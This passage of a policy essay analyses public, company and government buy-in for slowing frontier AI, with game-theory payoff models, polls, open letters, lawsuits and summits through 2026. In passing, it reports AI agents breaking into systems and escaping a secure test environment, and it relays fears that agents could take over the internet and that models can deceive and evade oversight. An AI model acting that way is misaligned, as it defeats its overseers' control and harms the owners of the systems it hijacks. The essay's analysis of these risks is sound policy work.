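Signers of the 2025 statement might hope that agreement among scientists would bring the public along. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on climate change. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed a "gateway" model, in which people who learn about a consensus first correct their estimate of how many scientists agree, then adjust their own beliefs, and finally become more willing to support action. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people. Those who read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming revised their estimates of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation. Their own beliefs about the climate changed by about a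 tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their support for public action did not directly increase.

So a consensus message can correct what people think scientists believe and still do little to raise support for a policy. An honest message about AI would also be weaker than the climate message, because researchers disagree about the size of the risk. A future consensus that superintelligence was safe might be more persuasive, since about half of adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted scientific organisations to determine the path of advanced AI. But it would have to overcome the fears about jobs and concentrated power, and evidence that people can control a machine doesn't show who will profit from it.

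A citizens' assembly would be a better test of informed support than either a public lecture or a single message. Its organisers choose members at random, give them evidence from opposing experts and have them discuss it over days or weeks. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, when 60 randomly selected people met over three weekends to advise on European policy. Stanford University and Meta had organised a larger online exercise the previous autumn, with more than 1,500 participants in four countries, but it dealt with how chatbots should behave. Neither group met to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. After weeks of studying that question, an assembly's members would no longer resemble the public they represent, so a government would still have to persuade everyone else to trust their conclusion.

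### How much the issue matters to voters

People can oppose something in a poll but care too little to act on it. The AP Voter Poll of about 100,000 voters in the November 2026 American midterm elections gave a rough measure of how much they cared about AI. Roughly six in ten said AI would hurt society more than help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies, poll shows*, 2026). In the same poll, more than half called government corruption crucial, and almost as many said the same of the cost of living (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

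Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' large victory. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) point to winners such as Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who campaigned on voters' unease about data centers. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says anger over data centers shaped key races. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

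Hashim's reading fits the evidence better. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, including states long considered out of reach, so a candidate who never mentioned data centers might also have won in Texas or Ohio. Still, a quarter of voters is a large group for an issue that was barely part of American politics in 2022, and a politician in a close race would be unwise to ignore it.

Voters did decide directly on data centers, passing more than 30 ballot measures to restrict them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Voters could also support them without having any opinion about superintelligence, since a data center affects its neighbours whatever its computers are doing. The practical effect could still be considerable. Hashim quotes a Goldman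 Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Local voters could therefore slow AI development before any national body had asked them about it.

Americans don't agree on whom to trust with AI, which weakens consent through elected bodies. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. Voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly over who should oversee the technology, with 28% choosing the tech industry itself, 26% the states and 24% Congress. A law passed by Congress would count as public consent in the constitutional sense, but three quarters of those voters would have preferred another overseer, or none.

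### Support from organisations

Support from unions and churches can show more commitment than poll responses, because these organisations can keep up pressure for years, while poll respondents promise nothing. In March 2026 about 40 organisations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute announced as a set of shared principles from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America also signed.

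This coalition is at least as politically varied as the one behind the 2025 statement, although its text is a list of principles rather than a single sentence. The extra length may have helped, because organisations have staff who can negotiate over a draft, and each added principle can attract a group that otherwise had little reason to sign. A teachers' union and a family institute, for example, probably signed because of different principles.

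Some of the names add little information, because the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI were already campaigning on the dangers of advanced AI. The unions and religious groups are more informative, because they can mobilise members who joined for other reasons. SAG-AFTRA, for instance, can make AI an issue in contract talks and call a strike over it. But a leader's signature doesn't show that the members agree, and a union that wanted to demonstrate their support could hold a ballot.

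## Buy-in from the companies that build AI

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023 and then went on building more powerful AI. Critics explain this by saying that talk of extinction makes a product sound impressive, and that the rules it leads to may hurt rivals more than the companies that asked for them. The signers say they are worried but that no company can stop alone, because the others would carry on. If the critics are right, the companies will resist any rule that would hurt them, but if the signers are telling the truth, they should welcome one that binds every company.

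### The charge of self-interest

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation convenient for people who want AI to go faster and judged that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, also thinks Anthropic's employees are sincere, but he faults the company for building AI anyway, arguing that if people that worried are willing to build it, everyone else will feel free to.

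Sincere people can still have a stake in the outcome. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

The charge is hard to test because a coordinated slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead whatever their motives. Amodei (2026) presents this as an advantage in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei thinks it probably lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he now proposes would cover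 frontier companies but not smaller ones, so it would be a poor way to suppress start-ups. But he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason for carrying on, a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company shows that safe practices are possible and competition pushes the others to copy them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this also draws rivals into a race towards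 superintelligence, and that Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still far too low.

### A game for two companies

The claim that nobody can stop alone describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. If only one races, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. The last column of the table subtracts 2 from each company's payoff whenever either one races, assuming that a dangerous system would harm both companies no matter who built it.

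| A | B | A's payoff, ignoring the danger | A's payoff, counting the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | −1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0 |

Without the danger, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Trust doesn't help, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would slow.

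Because of the danger, if B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing, so once both have slowed, neither wants to break away. But if B races, A still does better by racing, since 0 beats −1. It is stable for both to slow or for both to race, and which one happens depends on what each company expects of the other.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is then worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, on average, and racing is worth 2*p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If the loss from the danger is *d* instead of 2, slowing is better when *p* > 1/*d*. A company that puts the loss at 4 will slow even if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival will. One that puts the loss at 1 or less is back in the first game, where no amount of trust makes slowing better. Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore matters a great deal, even among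 people who agree that the risk is real.

A slowdown is harder to coordinate among more companies. Suppose there are four, and one company racing is enough to spoil the benefit of slowing for the rest. With the danger at 2, each company must think it more likely than not that all three of its rivals will slow. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs about 79% confidence in each, because 0.79 cubed is roughly one half.

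A public statement can raise *p*, because executives who learn that their rivals also fear the danger have more reason to expect restraint from them. But signing is easy, and a company that has already decided to race would gladly sign too, since it gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival slows. So assurance requires some way of checking what the companies do afterwards.

In June 2026, Anthropic floated a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company thought all the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Anthropic offered few specifics, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

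Unlike players in the game, who decide only once, real companies can change their decisions. They can slow down a little, see whether anyone follows, and speed up again if nobody does, which should make cooperation easier. This works only if they can see what their rivals are doing, and most AI development happens in private.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* describes the same trap. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Its request for tools covers only "automated AI development", so it would not threaten a company that sells, for example, a chatbot to dentists.

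Rank-and-file employees had help with the text. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. About two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a U.S.-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents then made the subject urgent.

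The list had 1,134 names at its launch on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), 1,224 a day later, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). About 86% of those 1,324 names were there at launch, so the organisers must have collected them before publishing the list, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023.

The signers included senior people at rival companies, but the companies themselves responded differently. Gold collected some of the official responses in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The staff figures come from Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

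| Company | Some senior signers | Signers among staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah | 546 of 5,567 (9.8%) | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | 350 of 10,473 (3.3%) | Endorsed it |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, a vice president for safety | 199 of 10,219 (1.9%) | No immediate reply |
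| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice president for research | No figure | Declined to comment |

Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn. They presumably include salespeople and lawyers whom nobody asked to sign, so the percentages are a poor measure of opinion among researchers. Nearly half the launch-day names came from Anthropic. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Of the three company heads who had signed the 2023 sentence, only Amodei seems to have signed this one, although Altman and Hassabis had both spoken in favour of being able to slow down.

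An executive's signature does not necessarily mean the company consents, as Meta's case shows. On the day its chief scientist's name appeared on the petition, the idea behind it was attacked by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who, unlike the chief scientist, decides what Meta builds. He argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

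Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but did want the option of one, with support from a third party. Asking for that option is also consistent with the game. Someone who believes that slowing down alone is the worst outcome can't sensibly promise to do it, but can ask for a way to slow down together.

The wording won over people who had rejected earlier texts. Dean Ball, who had called the 2025 statement counterproductive and now worked at OpenAI, signed this one. He wrote that he did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any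 resulting instruments would not become sprawling.

Critics quickly accused the signers of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The game explains why a company that fears its rivals would not stop alone, but it does not explain why the companies had not already built the tools. John Schulman, who signed, wanted them to start voluntarily before the government stepped in.

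The signers also left "pace" undefined. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability is created. Amodei uses it to mean ensuring that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. A company that did its safety work unusually fast would satisfy Amodei's definition without delaying anything.

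That same month, 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a second text, a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed this one too, though late, and Anthropic did not. A company can support both causes, but models are much harder to pace when thousands of strangers hold copies than when they stay on the company's own computers.

### A public offer and an antitrust suit

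On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further than the July text and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the July break-ins suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

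He had dismissed a pause in 2023 because he saw nothing useful to do with the time. Models were then so weak that studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma, but it means the companies had to build the risky systems before they could see any point in slowing down.

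His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Within hours, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed variations on the plan, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

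In that exchange, each company assures the others that it will slow down if they do, which is exactly what the game requires but also roughly what American competition law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one. Amodei recognized this and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", a passage that CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

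On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want triple damages and an order to stop the slowdown. Their case relies almost entirely on public remarks. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

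The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally let competitors lobby together, even for laws that would limit competition. That seems to protect the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, because it was addressed to the government. But the plaintiffs say the coordination began with that statement, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports, so a company lawyer who has read the complaint may hesitate to let the chief executive sign another.

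The suit also changes the payoffs. Suppose a joint slowdown costs each company more than 1 in expected damages. Slowing together is then worth less than the 2 a company gets by racing alone, so the agreement fails even between companies that trust each other completely. A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust law, because it has made no agreement, but slowing alone has the lowest payoff.

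No court has decided whether the companies made an illegal agreement. In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). A government waiver would remove the problem, but President Trump responded to the companies' plan by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

### Pledges, reversals and a six-week delay

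Companies can still act alone, but Anthropic's promises to do so have changed several times. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse.

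The game makes these reversals easy to understand. Unlike a conditional promise, a promise to stop regardless of what others do commits a company to the outcome worth −1. But when a company abandons a promise because it has become hard to keep, rivals trust its next one less. That makes every later agreement harder to reach, including the ones Anthropic now wants.

OpenAI paused training after the July break-ins and again in September, when its agents escaped a secure test environment a second time, as Fortune reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, welcomed the companies' temporary changes of pace that summer as a first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals can rely little on pauses that follow accidents, because nobody knows when they will start or end.

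In November 2026, Anthropic announced a planned six-week delay to pretraining its next model, which will now start in January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with safety progress by January. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", and that it released new models in September and November as usual.

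Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run probably matters less than it sounds. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

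Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research would have a larger effect if the company kept it up. The group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait recurs with each new model, so it slows the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates all depend on a model of how strong that feedback loop is, and the group stresses how uncertain the last ones are.

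Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Still, one would expect a fall if slowing alone were as ruinous as the companies say, though investors may also have thought six weeks was too short to matter. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to add more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities research. This may cost the company more than the delay. Amodei describes all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

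Letting evaluators in is probably the most useful thing a single company has done, because they could do the checking that a statement can't. OpenAI committed to this after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top". According to thezvi, neither has in practice given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, who have influence because a government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who is there at the company's invitation can at most report what it is doing.

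Amodei wants the law to bind every frontier company rather than relying on voluntary steps alone, but he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is about competition, so the other two would remain even if every company and country agreed to stop and inspectors could prove that they had. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If so, better verification might win his support for the ban that the 2025 signers want. Otherwise, he disagrees with them about the danger, and assurances about his rivals will not change his mind.

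## Buy-in from governments

A government can order every company within its borders to slow down at the same time, so that none would fall behind the others by doing so. But it can't give orders to other governments, so states that worry about AI risk falling behind if they slow down alone. So far they have dealt with this problem mostly by signing short, general declarations.

### Four summits

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each held one since.

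| Summit | Who signed | Who held back | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China | "Severe risks", with examples |
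| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | None; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | No major AI power | None; general support for secure and trustworthy AI |

The ministers in Seoul came closest to naming specific dangers. They described models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also agreed to work out the thresholds at which such abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

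In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. A year later, both signed a declaration in New Delhi that did not mention catastrophe and was not binding.

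Governments, like people who sign petitions, therefore seem more willing to sign a text with less content. The comparison is rough, because the United States changed presidents between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the French and Indian hosts cared more about investment and development than about extreme risks.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes founded around it as evidence that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. The first two summits support this reading, but the next two do not. Britain and the United States have also dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

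### A deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. They offered examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice of red lines to governments.

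Governments have not reached such an agreement, and less than four weeks remain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He had said much the same there a year earlier, two days after the call came out.

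Governments have agreed to a narrower red line before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything he wanted, and they set up no inspections, so their agreement is weak evidence that states would accept a limit on building AI itself.

### Why the Trump administration will not slow down

Within a day, President Trump rejected Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, mainly because of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also opposed a moratorium and argued that hasty regulation would lose the race. The risk of losing to China is a serious objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to Amodei's proposed slowdown, which would eventually include China.

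Officials have given several other reasons:

- **Existing law is enough.** Trump says the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them, and a new task force is considering how to apply liability laws, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).
- **Companies can slow down by themselves.** David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.
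- **The companies' request is suspicious.** Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.
- **Americans should make their own rules.** Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would "legislate and regulate" for them, and that other countries should do the same.

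Opponents of regulation also fear that the government could never afford the talent needed to judge the models, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic's contract with the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models is worth $2 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year, while the federal body for AI safety has an annual budget of $15 million. Congress could narrow this gap by spending more.

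Sacks overlooks the companies' main difficulty in his advice, which is that each of them does worst if it slows down alone. His point about liability is better, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. This holds only if the courts survive the damage and can still award compensation.

In practice, the administration controls AI more than its rhetoric suggests. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds more caution in two directives from June 2026, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Opponents of regulation had weakened the order before Trump signed it. But Anthropic and OpenAI now ask the administration every week to approve new users of their most advanced models, which the Hindustan Times calls a licensing regime in all but name. The Center for American Progress,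 a left-leaning think tank, agrees and objects that Trump took this power almost entirely in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. So the president accepts controls on AI that he can exercise and change himself, but refuses rules that would also bind him.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

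The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They monitor their models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company acts on them.

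The third layer is the most useful, because AI companies still do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers named no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and its own standard for passing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law provides no penalty for breaking it. The Hindustan Times judges that the accord adds little to what most of the companies were already doing.

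Like many brief statements, the accord left room for its supporters to interpret it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility". Both readings fit a clause in which the signers say it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into laws or regulations over time.

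On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. Under the government's new usage, the 2025 statement's call to prohibit superintelligence could also cover ordinary AI, such as the chatbot that helps people renew their passports.

Congress may go further than the accord. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to submit it for federal testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refuse. Members of both parties have introduced other bills since. Many Democrats want stronger rules, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026), and their party takes control of both houses in January. Trump could veto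 a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house, so its supporters would need his signature or many Republican votes. The clause about future laws would at least let him sign one without admitting he had changed course.

### What China says it wants

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control at all times and supported creating an international body within the United Nations. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back, which is plainly aimed at American limits on chip exports. In its July 2025 action plan, the government heavily emphasised building infrastructure and helping poorer countries use AI. At about the same time, it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

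A September 2024 safety framework from Chinese officials also includes the risk that future AI systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. None of these documents proposes a pause.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI is "a shared asset for all humanity" and that technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China is behind and would gain from sharing, and it risks little by making these demands while the United States is certain to refuse them. The demands are therefore poor evidence that China would accept inspectors in its own data centers. But American officials who say that China would race ahead during a pause are also guessing, because the United States has never offered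 one.

The two governments have agreed to a smaller step, a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi and Trump decided to set it up when Xi visited Washington in September, and they scheduled talks on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could keep either government from mistaking a runaway program for a deliberate attack. It would not slow AI development, and Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

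### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four proposed guardrails: people can make AI do what they want and step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

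Nobody knows how to meet the first of these for much stronger systems. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham the day before that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work well enough for substantially more capable AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Governments could therefore sign the principle without being able to carry it out.

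The third guardrail is more practical. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Amodei has proposed almost the same thing, and the companies accepted a weaker version in the White House Accord. Outside checking is thus the only measure the British government, the White House and the leading American companies have all endorsed in some form.

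Burnham presented his principles as a way to start a conversation about "guardrails", and pointed out that the word was Trump's. Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Britain has limited means of persuading the American president. Its AI Security Institute has lost its early access to new American models, after the administration asked that its own evaluators see them first. The G20 can act without the United States. At its Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the Americans did not attend, it adopted a declaration with passages on AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But a compact on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States, where most of the frontier companies are.

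The timetable is also slow. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost eleven months after the deadline in the red lines call. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could come well before then. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long. The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so governments could start on them sooner.

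### When would it pay a state to stop?

Trump and Johnson assume a moratorium would be against America's interests. Two papers from May 2026 use game theory to test this sort of claim and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Roussel and colleagues imagine two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss of *C*. A state that races is faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses takes no such risk.

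Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so *W* = 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. In one of the paper's settings, a state that breaks the pause wins about 82% of the time, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). A joint pause is stable when this is less than 0.5, which requires *C* to be above about 1.6, meaning a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. A state whose rival is already racing pauses only when *C* is above 8.9. Between these two values, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, as in the company game when the danger counts.

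The first three rows below apply the paper's formulas to evenly matched states in settings the paper considers. In the last row, the risk changes but the racer's speed advantage stays the same.

| Assumptions | A joint pause is stable when *C* is above | A state pauses against a racing rival when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
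| Winner takes all, but more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, 5% risk | 6.8 | 32 |

The estimate of risk matters most. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. A government that put the risk at 5% would need to believe a catastrophe would be more than four times as bad before it would keep to a joint pause.

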